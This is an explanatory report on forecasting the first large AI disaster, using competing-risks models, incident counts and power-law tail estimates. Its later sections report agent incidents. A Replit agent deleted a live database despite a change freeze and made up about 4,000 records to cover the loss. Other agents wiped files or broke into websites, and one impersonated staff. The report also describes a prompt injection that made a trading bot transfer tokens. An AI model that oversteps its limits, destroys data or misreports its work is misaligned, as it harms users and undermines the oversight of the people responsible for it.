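| 1,000 deaths | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 3% | 97% | about 300 years |

A disaster with an average wait of 50 years can come long before or after the fiftieth year. Half the time it comes within 35 years. The chance that it comes in the first year is 2%, and the chance is the same in each later year if it hasn't happened yet.

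### Adding a deadline

Most published forecasts have a deadline, so a forecaster often needs the chance that a domain comes first *and* does so before a given date. With constant rates this is the domain's share multiplied by the chance that any domain has a serious event in time:

chance that A comes first within t years = (r_A / R) × (1 − exp(−R × t))

The same expression appears in *Nonparametric competing risks analysis using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees (BART)* (2018), where the competing events are different causes of failure. As t grows, the last bracket approaches 1, so the formula approaches r_A/R.

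| Threshold | A first within ten years | B first within ten years | No serious event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 97% | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 100 deaths | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

B is about 32 times as likely as A to reach the thousand-death threshold first, but most likely neither will reach it in the next ten years. A forecaster can therefore be confident that B will reach it before A while thinking that B probably won't reach it soon.

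Each domain is also less likely to have the first serious event by a given date than to have any serious event by then. Over 50 years, with a threshold of 100 deaths, B has a 39% chance of at least one serious event but only a 32% chance of having the first. The 7-point difference is the chance that both domains have a serious event and A's comes earlier. If regulators eliminated every harm in A, B's chance of coming first within 50 years would rise from 32% to 39% without B becoming any more dangerous.

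A published forecast about a single domain usually gives the chance that something happens by a date, not the chance that it happens first. A forecaster who uses such numbers can convert each chance into a rate and put the rates into the first-domain formula. If events occur at a constant rate, a chance p of at least one event within t years implies a rate of −ln(1 − p)/t per year. For example, a 10% chance over ten years implies about 0.0105 events a year. Comparing the published chances directly gives nearly the same answer when they are small, but not when they are large. Two domains with chances of 99% and 90% over the same period look almost equal, but the 99% domain has twice the rate and would come first two times in three.

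### The crossover threshold

The table of rates shows A and B level at exactly 100 deaths. To find such a crossover threshold directly, set the two exceedance rates equal:

frequency A × (threshold/m)^(−alpha A) = frequency B × (threshold/m)^(−alpha B)

Collecting the powers of threshold/m on one side and solving gives

crossover threshold = m × (frequency A / frequency B)^(1/(alpha A − alpha B))

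In the example, A is 1,000 times as frequent as B, and the two alphas differ by 1.5. The crossover is therefore 1,000^(1/1.5), which is 100 deaths. The odds on either side of it follow a simple rule:

odds of A against B = (crossover threshold / threshold)^(alpha A − alpha B)

The odds that A comes first are 10^1.5, or about 32 to 1, when the threshold is ten times below the crossover, and B has the same odds when it is ten times above, which is why the 97% and the 3% change places in the table. The prediction is much less certain closer to the crossover. At a threshold of 50 deaths, the minimum that the Forecasting Research Institute used, A would come first 74% of the time.

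Some pairs of domains have no crossover. The more frequent domain leads at every threshold if the alphas are equal or if it also has the heavier tail. A hard limit on event size can produce a crossover that the formula does not include. For example, if no event in A could kill more than 40 people, B would be certain to reach a threshold of 41 deaths first.

The formula also assumes that both power laws start from the same minimum size. Where they don't, with minimums m_A and m_B, the crossover becomes

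(frequency A × m_A^(alpha A) / (frequency B × m_B^(alpha B)))^(1/(alpha A − alpha B))

This holds as long as the result is above both minimums. If B still had one event every ten years but each killed at least ten people, the crossover would fall from 100 deaths to about 46.

An error in the inputs moves the crossover further when the two domains' tails are more similar. If B's true frequency is ten times the forecaster's estimate, the crossover in the example falls from 100 deaths to about 22. If it is a tenth of the estimate, the crossover rises to about 460. Errors of that size would hardly be surprising for a rare domain. If A's alpha were 1 instead of 2, the alphas would differ by only 0.5. The crossover would then be a million deaths, and the same tenfold errors would move it to 10,000 or 100 million. When two domains have similar tails, a forecaster probably shouldn't quote a crossover,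 especially since alpha is itself hard to estimate from few events. It would be safer to give the odds at the thresholds that matter.

### How large the first disaster will be

The first event to reach a threshold will usually exceed it, and by how much depends on the domain. The events in a Pareto domain that reach the threshold follow another Pareto distribution, which has the same alpha but starts at the threshold. Half of them are larger than

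median size = threshold × 2^(1/alpha)

The median first disaster is 1.4 times the threshold if it comes from A and 4 times if it comes from B. With a threshold of ten deaths, it would kill 14 people or 40 people, respectively. The difference is greater among the largest events. One in ten of A's qualifying events is at least 3.2 times the threshold, compared with at least 100 times for B.

The first disaster to reach a low threshold will therefore almost never be the first to reach a high one. The probability that the first event with at least ten deaths kills at least a thousand people is the ratio of the summed exceedance rates at the two thresholds, 0.0033/1.032, or about 0.3%. Nearly all of that probability comes from B. If the first event comes from B, it has a 1 in 10 chance of killing at least a thousand people, compared with 1 in 10,000 if it comes from A.

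With a threshold of a thousand deaths, a forecaster who warned that B would reach it first would have a 97% chance of being right. On average, though, about 315 disasters with at least ten deaths would happen before the first with at least a thousand. Most of them would come from A, so people living through them might reasonably conclude that the forecaster was wrong.

### When rates change

AI use is growing, so a constant rate of events is a poor assumption for a forecast that covers many years. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which models catastrophic risk from frontier AI by the frequency and severity of events, estimates frequency by dividing the number of events in a period by the period's length. This gives an average over the period, which will be too low for the years ahead if events are becoming more common.

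The first-domain formula extends to changing rates with one alteration. Let r_B(t) be B's exceedance rate at time t, and let H(t) be the sum of all the domains' exceedance rates accumulated between now and time t. Then

chance that B comes first = ∫ r_B(t) × exp(−H(t)) dt

As before, exp(−H(t)) is the chance that nothing serious has happened by time t, and r_B(t) × dt is the chance that B has a serious event in the short interval dt that follows. Rodríguez (2001) gives this integral for deaths from several causes in the lecture notes *Competing Risks*, and recommends a chapter of Kalbfleisch and Prentice's textbook for the full theory. The integral rarely has a simple solution, but a spreadsheet can approximate it by dividing the future into short steps, multiplying B's rate by the chance that nothing has happened yet and by the length of the step, and adding up the results.

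Suppose B's frequency starts at 0.1 a year and doubles every year, while A's stays the same and neither alpha changes. Numerical integration gives the following results.

| Threshold | B first, constant rates | B first, B doubling yearly | Expected wait, constant rates | Expected wait, B doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 3% | 7% | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 deaths | 50% | 95% | 50 years | 5.2 years |
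| 1,000 deaths | 97% | 99.9% | 307 years | 7.0 years |

At a threshold of ten deaths, B's growth barely matters because the first event usually arrives within a year, before B's rate has doubled. At a hundred deaths, neither domain is likely to produce a serious event in the first few years, so B's growth has time to take effect. After five years, B's exceedance rate is 32 times its starting value, while A's is unchanged. B's growth lowers the crossover threshold, where each domain has an even chance of coming first, from 100 deaths to about 25.

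Growth makes the faster-growing domain more likely to come first, even if the other has the heavier tail. If A's frequency doubled every year and B's stayed constant, A's chance of coming first would rise from 3% to 96% even at a threshold of a thousand deaths. This result is doubtful because the expected wait would be almost 12 years, by which time A would be producing over 300,000 fatal events a year. If A's doubling stopped after three years, at eight times the original frequency, B would still reach the thousand-death threshold first about 80% of the time.

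B's advantage at a hundred deaths holds up better under the same test. If B also stopped doubling after three years, it would still come first 87% of the time, with an expected wait of about 13 years. A forecaster who uses a growth rate should therefore say how long the growth lasts, because at high thresholds its duration can matter as much as its rate.

If every domain's rate grows at the same pace, each domain keeps the same share of the total rate and the same chance of coming first. Birnbaum shows that when rates rise and fall in fixed proportion, a cause's chance of being the first in any period is its share of the total rate multiplied by the chance that anything happens in that period. MIT OpenCourseWare treats a changing rate as a constant rate on a clock that runs at an uneven speed. Common growth speeds up this clock for all the domains together. If both A and B doubled yearly,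 the wait at the hundred-death threshold would fall from 50 years to about 4.5, but each would still come first half the time. Predicting which domain comes first therefore requires knowing how fast each domain grows relative to the others, and predicting when also requires knowing the absolute growth rates.

When only one domain grows, its share of first disasters also depends on the deadline. If B doubles every year and the threshold is a hundred deaths, B accounts for 59% of first disasters that occur within a year, 89% of those within five years, and 95% overall. Two forecasters who agree on every rate and growth rate could still give different odds if one was asked about 2027 and the other about 2031.

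### What independence assumes

The integral holds even if the domains affect one another, provided that r_B(t) is B's rate in a world that has not yet had a serious event from any domain. Forecasters seldom estimate that rate. They usually estimate how often one domain, such as biological weapons, would produce a disaster if nothing else could happen. The two rates are equal if the domains are independent but can differ if they aren't. Birnbaum warns that independence is often unrealistic. In Birnbaum's example, insurers priced policies on married couples as if the two lives were independent, although people who live together share many hazards.

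Observing which disaster comes first won't show whether the independence assumption was right. *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) shows that, without assuming independence, researchers cannot use records of when each subject failed and from which cause to recover the rate each risk would have had on its own, however many records they collect. Rodríguez illustrates this with two models, one with linked causes and one with independent causes, that produce exactly the same observable data. AI forecasters will have even less data, because they will observe only one first disaster. Evidence about links between domains has to come from studying how the systems work and how smaller failures have spread.

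### A cause that strikes two domains

Consumer chatbots, coding agents and hospital software may all run on the same foundation model, so one defect could cause disasters in several domains together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes a smaller version of this problem in the cost of AI usage. A provider can treat each customer's costs as independent until a shock hits all customers at once. One of the paper's examples is a prompt injection (hidden text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions) that spreads from tool to tool.

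If one cause can produce a serious event in both domains at once, adding their exceedance rates counts that event twice. Rodríguez therefore treats the combination as a separate type of failure. If domains A and B each have an exceedance rate of 0.01 a year at a hundred deaths, and 0.002 of each comes from a defect that affects both, the three types are A alone at 0.008, B alone at 0.008 and both together at 0.002, for a total of 0.018. Each domain comes first alone 44% of the time, and they tie 11% of the time. The expected wait is 56 years, instead of the 50 that double counting would give.

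Separate curves for each domain can also miss a disaster. A defect that killed 60 people through chatbots and 60 through hospital software wouldn't reach a hundred deaths in either domain, but it would if all the harm from one defect counted as one event. The forecaster would need to add a domain for shared failures and estimate its rate. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* notes that there is too little loss data on AI catastrophes to fit the strength of such links directly, and recommends using cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model updates as analogues.

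### One event that triggers another

Poisson models also assume that one event doesn't make another more likely. *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps* (2026), a paper on insurance mathematics, describes this assumption as often unrealistic for catastrophe and cyber insurance, where one trigger can set off a cascade of claims. Events can also be *self-exciting*, meaning that each one raises the rate of later ones. A successful attack with an AI-designed pathogen might do this if it showed other groups that the method worked.

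When events cluster, the exceedance rate no longer determines the expected wait for the first one. Suppose B's serious events at a hundred deaths always arrived in bursts of five. The expected number of events would still be 0.01 a year, but the first would have to wait for a burst, and bursts would arrive at only 0.002 a year. B would come first 17% of the time instead of 50%, and the expected wait for the first event in either domain would rise from 50 years to 83. MIT OpenCourseWare covers a simpler case in which arrivals always come in pairs, and counts each pair as a single incident to restore the Poisson process. A forecast of the first disaster should likewise use the rate of bursts that contain at least one serious event.

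Small events in one domain can also trigger large ones in another. Suppose one in 10,000 of A's fatal events set off an event in B that killed at least a hundred people, perhaps because an agent's mistake in an office network spread to a power grid. A has 100 fatal events a year, so this would add 0.01 a year to B's exceedance rate and double it. B would then come first two times in three. This result assumes that the forecaster assigns each disaster to the domain where the deaths occur. If the forecaster instead assigned it to the domain where the failure started, A would come first two times in three.

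### A smaller disaster that changes behaviour

People will react to AI disasters, and their reaction will change the rates of later ones. The reaction to the first disaster at a given threshold comes too late to change which disaster was first, but it can change the forecast for any higher threshold, which will usually be reached later.

In the example, the first disaster with at least ten deaths takes about a year and almost always comes from A. If governments respond by permanently halving A's frequency, A's chance of causing the first disaster with at least a hundred deaths falls from 50% to about 34%. After a response aimed at the last disaster, the next larger one is therefore likely to come from somewhere else, even though people are safer overall. If the response instead halves both frequencies, the chances stay even but the expected wait grows to about 99 years.

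*Reflection on modern methods* (2021) contrasts competing-risks models with *illness-death* models, which allow for this kind of change. In an illness-death model, a healthy person can die directly or fall ill first, and the death rate can differ before and after the illness begins. A forecaster could treat a ten-death disaster as the illness and a hundred-death disaster as the death, using different rates before and after the smaller disaster. The later rates would have to account for how governments and companies might respond, which is probably the hardest part of the calculation to estimate.

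## Estimating frequent harms in consumer products and software

The calculations so far used invented rates. For consumer products and software, a forecaster can replace some of them with recorded rates, because many small harms already occur in both. The records are a fair guide to how often things go wrong, but a poor guide to how bad the worst cases could be.

### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harms and near-harms from AI systems. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts those reports by type and severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of June 10, 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents.

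| Type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These categories group incidents by type of risk rather than by the product or setting involved. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot might be classed as a system failure or as human-computer interaction, so the 42 incidents in the human-computer interaction category aren't a count of chatbot harms. According to MIT, fraud and scams made up a growing share of incidents between 2021 and 2025, and about half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The typical recorded AI incident is therefore more like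 an investment scam that uses a faked celebrity than like the disasters usually listed.

Calculating a frequency also requires counting entries over a set period, which the database's entry numbers make possible. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 roundup listed another 108 and the August 2026 roundup another 148, and the gap in numbering between those two roundups implies 109 more, for a total of 466 in a year. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry on the database's home page was number 1828, so editors had added roughly 210 since the end of July, a rate about 80% higher than in the same months of 2025.

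Those are the dates on which editors added the entries, though, and the incidents can be much older. Atherton puts eleven of the 148 entries for May to July 2026 in a group about chatbots and self-harm or violence, and another eleven in a group about agents and cybersecurity. At least eight of the chatbot incidents happened in 2025 or earlier, while at least six of the agent incidents happened within the three months. Multiplying each count by four, to get 44 incidents a year, would therefore be an unreliable estimate of how often either kind happens. Atherton warns against reading the groups as frequencies, partly because they reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the entries include a run about Kosovo because Atherton looked for older cases there.

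A forecaster should sort incidents by the date they happened and expect the counts for the latest months to rise as late reports arrive. Insurers face the same delay, and they set money aside for losses that customers have had but not yet reported.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects cases automatically from the news and has a much larger total, about 18,935 in mid-November 2026. It had about 18,100 in early October, which suggests a rate of some 8,000 cases a year, more than ten times the database's. This rate is rough, because two totals from mid-September differ by almost 600, and the lower one, 17,048, appeared beside a later news item than the higher one, 17,629.

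The monitor also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. Six of the sixteen entries at the top of its list in November were hazards, including a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese data-centre parts. Counts based on press reports also miss every harm that no journalist covers.

### Why severity ratings are not deaths or dollars

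The tracker rates each incident's severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") for each of ten kinds of harm. (The data also contain zeros, which Giudici and colleagues treat as no recorded harm.) The ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank harms but don't measure how far apart they are. For example, an incident that harmed airline passengers and crew is rated 4 for physical harm, and one that harmed warehouse workers is rated 2. We can tell from these ratings that the first was worse, but not whether it was twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

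A tail exponent depends on exactly that missing information. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. Suppose a forecaster fits a Pareto law to the share of incidents at the top rating, four steps above the bottom one:

alpha = ln(1,498/10) / (4 × ln(size of one step))

Alpha is about 1.8 if each step up the scale means twice as much money, about 0.54 if it means ten times as much, and about 0.27 if it means a hundred times as much. The same ratings therefore fit a fairly light tail or an extremely heavy one, depending on a ratio that the forecaster has to assume.

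The question can't be settled from the labels either. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, a "catastrophic" financial loss exceeds $100 billion. Ten AI incidents of that size would have been hard to miss, so either the word has a different meaning in the tracker or some of the ratings are wrong. Language models assign the ratings. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers, but it covered only ten incidents, far too few to test the rare top ratings.

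Giudici and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread across the five severity levels, without assigning a value to any level. Environmental and infrastructure harms are the most "concentrated" on this measure because nearly all of them have the same severity rating, which is closer to the opposite of a heavy tail. They score 0.461 on the main index, which would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. They rank last on the paper's separate measure of severity, and Giudici and colleagues caution that a high concentration score doesn't mean greater severity.

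The ratings are still useful for finding cases. A forecaster can select the incidents rated 4 or 5, read the reports, and record the deaths and dollar losses by hand.

### Use multiplied by incidents per unit of use

A count of past incidents is a poor guide to next year's if people are using AI far more. The *exposure method* separates the two:

incidents = amount of use × incidents per unit of use

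Total road deaths can rise even as driving gets safer if people drive enough extra miles, so safety researchers track deaths per mile.

Trout and colleagues include an attempt by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to do the same for AI. The company built one index for incidents and another for use, dividing each data series by its 2023 value and averaging the results. The incident index combines generative-AI cases from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about content they removed or reported and accounts they banned. The use index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts twice.

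From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold, or roughly 100% a year, while use grew 19.3-fold, or roughly 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%.

When the company tested this by leaving out one series at a time, the ratio still fell by between 69% and 89%. Leaving out both the database and the lawsuits made it rise sharply, partly because the remaining company disclosures have little data for 2023. The improvement was much smaller in the only comparison within a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by only about 12%.

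Trout and colleagues call the incident index weak. It mixes harms that happened with those a company prevented and those a plaintiff alleges. An AI company that spends more on detection will appear to have more incidents. The index has only three yearly data points, and businesses seldom publicise their own failures. The number of lawsuits also depends heavily on the definition. The index contains 173 over three years, while the same report mentions some 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025 alone.

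The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since the report argues that insurers can profitably cover AI agents. Many of the coauthors work for insurers and brokers, and two work for OpenAI and Anthropic. The direction of the finding is still plausible because so much new use is routine, but the 80% figure is much less certain.

The method helps forecasters because use and the rate of incidents per unit of use can change separately, which a forecast that only extended the trend in total incidents would miss. Over the two years, use grew about 4.4-fold a year while the rate fell each year to about 0.44 times its previous level, so incidents grew about 1.9-fold a year. If use only doubled each year and the rate kept falling as before, incidents would drop by about 11% a year. If use doubled each year and the rate stopped falling, incidents would also double each year.

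### The largest losses are growing

The same report presents evidence that the worst incidents are getting worse. Its example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. For 2026 Trout and colleagues point to wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions or tens of millions, and they mention multi-billion-dollar copyright cases only in a footnote. (A forecaster with a dollar threshold should decide whether a copyright settlement is a disaster, or one might win the forecast.)

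The record loss tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if the severity distribution stays the same. The largest of n events drawn from a Pareto distribution is typically around n^(1/alpha) times the minimum size. If incidents become 3.8 times as common, the typical record becomes 3.8 times as large with alpha = 1, and about 14 times as large with alpha = 0.5. The jump from one customer's refund to a solar company's contracts is far bigger than either increase. But Trout and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate a trend, and an allegation in a lawsuit isn't a measured loss. The cases do show that AI systems now take part in decisions where much more money is at stake, so we probably can't infer much about today's upper limit from 2022 loss data.

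### Chatbots and deaths

The number of wrongful-death suits gives only a rough idea of how often chatbots contribute to deaths. A law firm's page that Trout and colleagues consulted in May 2026 reported an eighth such suit against OpenAI. They also cite a suit from March alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to kill himself. The AI Incident Database includes a suicide in Montreal, a killing in Maine and a mass shooting at Florida State University, all allegedly linked to ChatGPT. Some families never sue and some suits will fail, so the number of suits could understate or overstate the number of deaths that chatbots helped cause.

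The exposure method gives a second estimate. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users die by suicide at the earlier rate of nine per 100,000 people a year, about 45,000 of them die that way each year. If conversations with ChatGPT contributed to one in 10,000 of those deaths, they would contribute to four or five a year, and at one in 1,000, about 45. Both shares are assumptions, but they show that the number of deaths could be considerably larger than the handful of lawsuits.

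Either way, nearly all of these events kill one person. They are frequent, but the tail is thin because one user's death doesn't make a stranger's more likely. Even over many years, forty-five separate deaths a year don't amount to a single event with fifty deaths. Someone who plans a mass shooting with a chatbot's help could kill dozens, but the weapon and the crowd would limit the toll, as they do for other shooters.

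A shared defect can change this, because all the deaths it caused would count as one event under the rule suggested earlier. The possible death toll depends on how long the defect lasts. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update after about three days, during which around 370 users would have died by suicide anyway. To cause 100 extra deaths in that time, the update would have had to raise the suicide rate among all users by 27%, which seems very unlikely. A defect that went unnoticed for a year would need to raise the rate by only 0.2% to cause as many deaths.

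Nobody could detect the rise implied by that second number in the death statistics, because random variation alone would move a yearly total of 45,000 by a couple of hundred. A chatbot that talked some users out of suicide could also lower the total by the same amount without anyone noticing. The evidence would have to come from conversation logs, which mostly become public through individual court cases. Whether chatbots are ever found to have reached a threshold of 100 deaths may therefore depend as much on the standard of proof as on how many deaths they cause.

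Other consumer products can fail for many people at once. Atherton lists a report that Google's Android earthquake alerts underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions. It is unclear how many people a warning would have saved, and whether the system counts as AI depends on the definition. Still, a product that people rely on in an emergency has a far greater chance of causing extreme harm than one they use for conversation.

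Fraud can produce a large total loss from many small ones. In a Taiwanese case in the AI Incident Database, prosecutors accused a romance-scam ring that used voice-changing software of taking at least $28 million from more than 20,000 people, an average of about $1,400 each. No single defect links the victims, so counting by shared defect would make this more than 20,000 small events. A forecaster who counted each criminal network as one event would need a separate estimate for fraud, and would probably find it among the leading candidates for a $1 billion loss.

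### How large one faulty update can be

Software has a better precedent for a very large accident, although AI didn't cause it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the losses in the United States at "some tens of billions" of dollars and place such an outage in a category below $50 billion. Losses of that size are at least ten times a $1 billion threshold but fall short of the $100 billion threshold used by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

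The loss was so large because CrowdStrike's software had deep access to its customers' machines and the faulty update reached them all within hours. The same mistake in a program with a hundred users would have disrupted only those hundred people. An AI coding agent that wrote or approved a similar update could do similar damage without being especially capable or having any harmful aim, if it worked on widely used software whose owner didn't test or stage the release.

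This makes the CrowdStrike outage a reasonable measure of severity but a weaker guide to frequency, since it is a single event that became a benchmark only because it was so large.

### Coding agents and the breaches of 2026

So far, AI coding agents have harmed one customer at a time. Trout and colleagues describe an agent from the software company Replit that was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live business database and made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites further cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents destroyed databases or wiped home directories with a single command. In November 2026 the OECD listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's year of lecture notes during a routine edit. The professor later recovered the files.

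Backups are the main reason these incidents stay small, so a forecaster should look for agents whose actions backups can't undo. Xu and colleagues scored agents' actions on five features, including how many assets an action could affect. Irreversibility mattered most to their ranking of risky behaviour. However, their dollar figures come largely from simulated customers, because there is no history yet of settled insurance claims for AI agents.

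The breaches of 2026 reached more important systems. According to the OECD, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website in June, and the government responded in November by announcing an AI safety regulator. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late October, agents under evaluation by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Trout and colleagues describe another agent that took two hours to gain read and write access to the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform, which had more than 40,000 users.

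The documented sums are small by comparison. One of the clearer figures is $200,000, the value of the tokens that a trading bot linked to xAI's Grok transferred in May after a user sent it instructions in Morse code. A $1 billion loss would be 5,000 times as large.

The breaches are better evidence about frequency than about severity, and it would be a mistake to put them into a severity distribution as losses of nearly zero. A test agent that uses its access only to complete its task does little damage, but a criminal or an agent that starts deleting things could do a great deal with the same access. The forecaster therefore has to estimate what share of breaches would lead to a large loss. The recorded losses may also be small partly because the breaches are recent, since the costs of investigations, repairs and lost business take months to add up.

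### Whether a few providers make the tail heavier

With three companies holding over 80% of the market for foundation models, one defect could hit thousands of businesses together. Xu and colleagues show why an insurer can't escape this by taking on more customers. Suppose that in a normal year the average loss per customer is $10,000, but that in one year out of a hundred a shared failure raises it to $1 million. If Z is the chance of a shared failure, the variance of the average loss approaches

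Z × (1 − Z) × ($1,000,000 − $10,000)²

as the number of customers grows. The square root is about $98,500, roughly five times the mean of $19,900, and no number of extra customers will reduce it further.

For a forecast of the first disaster, the effect depends on the threshold. Imagine 10,000 firms that would each lose $1 million if their model failed. The firms divide equally among the providers, and each provider has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. (The numbers are invented, and the providers fail independently.)

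| Number of providers | Failures a year | Loss per failure | Rate at $1 billion | Rate at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $1 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | $100 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.003 | $3.3 billion | 0.003 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | $10 billion | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The expected loss is $10 million a year in every row. Concentration makes losses less frequent but more severe. A market with three providers has losses of at least $1 billion more often than a monopoly does, because any of the three can fail and each failure is large enough to reach that amount. The monopoly is more dangerous only at the $5 billion threshold.

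Concentration in this example also limits how large a loss can be, whereas a power law has no maximum. The largest possible loss is the number of customers multiplied by what each one loses. Large losses are more likely than they would be with separate failures, but they cluster near this maximum and can't exceed it unless one provider's failure causes others to fail.

Real providers are less fragile than those in the example. Trout and colleagues point out that each runs several families of models with different weaknesses, that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and that companies patch flaws quickly. They know of attacks that could spread through many agents, but these have so far been demonstrations and have not caused a major loss. Backups help most when a model goes offline, because the failure is obvious. They help much less when a model keeps running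 but gives subtly wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

AI agents also share cloud companies and applications, so counting only the failures of model providers would understate the chance of a shared loss. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking on which agents run. A bug in a popular application can also affect many users. For example, researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce.

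### Exceedance rates for chatbots and software

The ranges below use the harm thresholds in the two Metaculus questions, but not Metaculus's rule on causes. Chatbots would most likely qualify through the number of deaths, and software through the dollar value of the damage. Very few of the inputs to these estimates have a source.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious behavioural defects in widely used chatbots | 0.3 to 3 a year | assumed, around one known case in 2025 |
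| Share of those defects that kill at least 100 people | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | assumed |
| Alpha for chatbot defects above 100 deaths | 1 to 2 | assumed |
| Faulty software updates that cost at least $10 billion | 0.05 a year | one sourced event (CrowdStrike) in an assumed 20 years |
| Share of such updates that AI will cause | 2% to 50% | assumed |
| Alpha for faulty updates | 0.5 to 1 | assumed |

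Multiplying the frequencies by the shares, and using alpha to move between thresholds, gives these exceedance rates per year.

| Setting | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbots | 0.0003 to 0.3 | 0.000003 to 0.03 | assumed |
| Software | 0.003 to 0.25 | 0.00005 to 0.006 | one sourced event, otherwise assumed |

The software estimate starts from the rate at $10 billion, so a heavier tail (a lower alpha) lowers the rate at $1 billion and raises it at $200 billion. The top of the $1 billion range therefore uses alpha = 1, and the top of the $200 billion range uses alpha = 0.5. A consistent scenario would use the same alpha at both thresholds.

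Extrapolating from the small losses gives a similar but wider range for software. If between 5 and 50 agent failures a year cost at least $200,000 each (again an assumption), the rate at $1 billion is between 0.001 and 0.7 a year for the same two values of alpha. This agreement is weak evidence, since ranges this wide would overlap with almost any estimate. The CrowdStrike estimate is preferable because it extrapolates the power law over a factor of ten instead of 5,000.

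All these rates are for roughly the next year. The incident index suggests that small incidents are doubling every year, but there is no good evidence yet on whether large ones are increasing as fast.

The range for chatbots would narrow most with better information on the share of defects that kill at least 100 people, since uncertainty about that share accounts for a factor of 100 in the thousandfold range at the lower threshold. For software, the most useful information would be the share of large faulty updates that AI will cause. Software companies could help estimate it by recording which of their failed releases an AI agent wrote or approved, including those they caught in time.

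## Estimating a heavy tail from few events

The estimates for chatbots and software used assumed values of alpha. If a domain has a record of large events, a forecaster can estimate alpha from that instead. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a procedure for this, which Clauset later applied to terrorism. The terrorism study covered nearly a thousand large attacks, far more events than anyone has for AI. Even so, different ways of fitting the same data gave chances of an attack as deadly as September 11 that ranged from almost zero to over a half.

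### Fitting the tail

The forecaster first chooses a lower cut-off, m, and sets aside every event below it. Setting m too low includes events that don't follow the law and distort alpha, while setting it too high throws away good data. Clauset and colleagues try each possible cut-off and keep the one where the fitted curve lies closest to the recorded sizes. In their tests this worked well with about 1,000 or more events above the cut-off.

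The next step is to find the alpha that makes the recorded sizes most probable, which statisticians call the *maximum likelihood* estimate. For n events with sizes x₁ to xₙ, all at or above m, it is

alpha = n / (ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + ... + ln(xₙ/m))

and its standard error is about alpha/√n. (Clauset and colleagues' own alpha, like Newman's, is one higher.)

Suppose five AI incidents have cost $10 million, $14 million, $20 million, $50 million and $300 million, and the cut-off is $10 million. The natural logarithms of each cost divided by the cut-off add up to 6.04, so alpha is 5/6.04, or 0.83, with a standard error of 0.37. At that alpha, about 1 in 110 incidents above the cut-off would cost at least $3 billion. The share would be 1 in 14 if alpha were one standard error lower, and 1 in 930 if it were one standard error higher. Clauset and colleagues advise caution with fewer than about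 50 events.

A common shortcut is to plot a histogram on logarithmic axes and measure the slope of a straight line through it. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 simulated values with a true alpha of 1.5 and got estimates between 0.2 and 0.5. The standard errors were small, so a user could not have told from the output that the estimates were wrong.

The formula produces an alpha even when the sizes don't follow a power law, so the forecaster has to test the fit. Clauset and colleagues simulate thousands of data sets from the fitted law and count how many deviate more from a power law than the real data do. They reject the power law if one in ten or fewer do. Passing the test is weak evidence when the record is short. With 100 simulated values or fewer, the test generally failed to reject a power law even when the values came from an exponential or *lognormal* distribution (one in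 which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve).

A *likelihood-ratio test* compares the power law with such alternatives by checking which distribution makes the recorded sizes more probable, and whether the difference is too large to be chance. Sometimes the result doesn't clearly favor either distribution. This is a serious problem for a forecaster, because two distributions that fit the recorded sizes about equally well can give very different probabilities for events larger than any on record.

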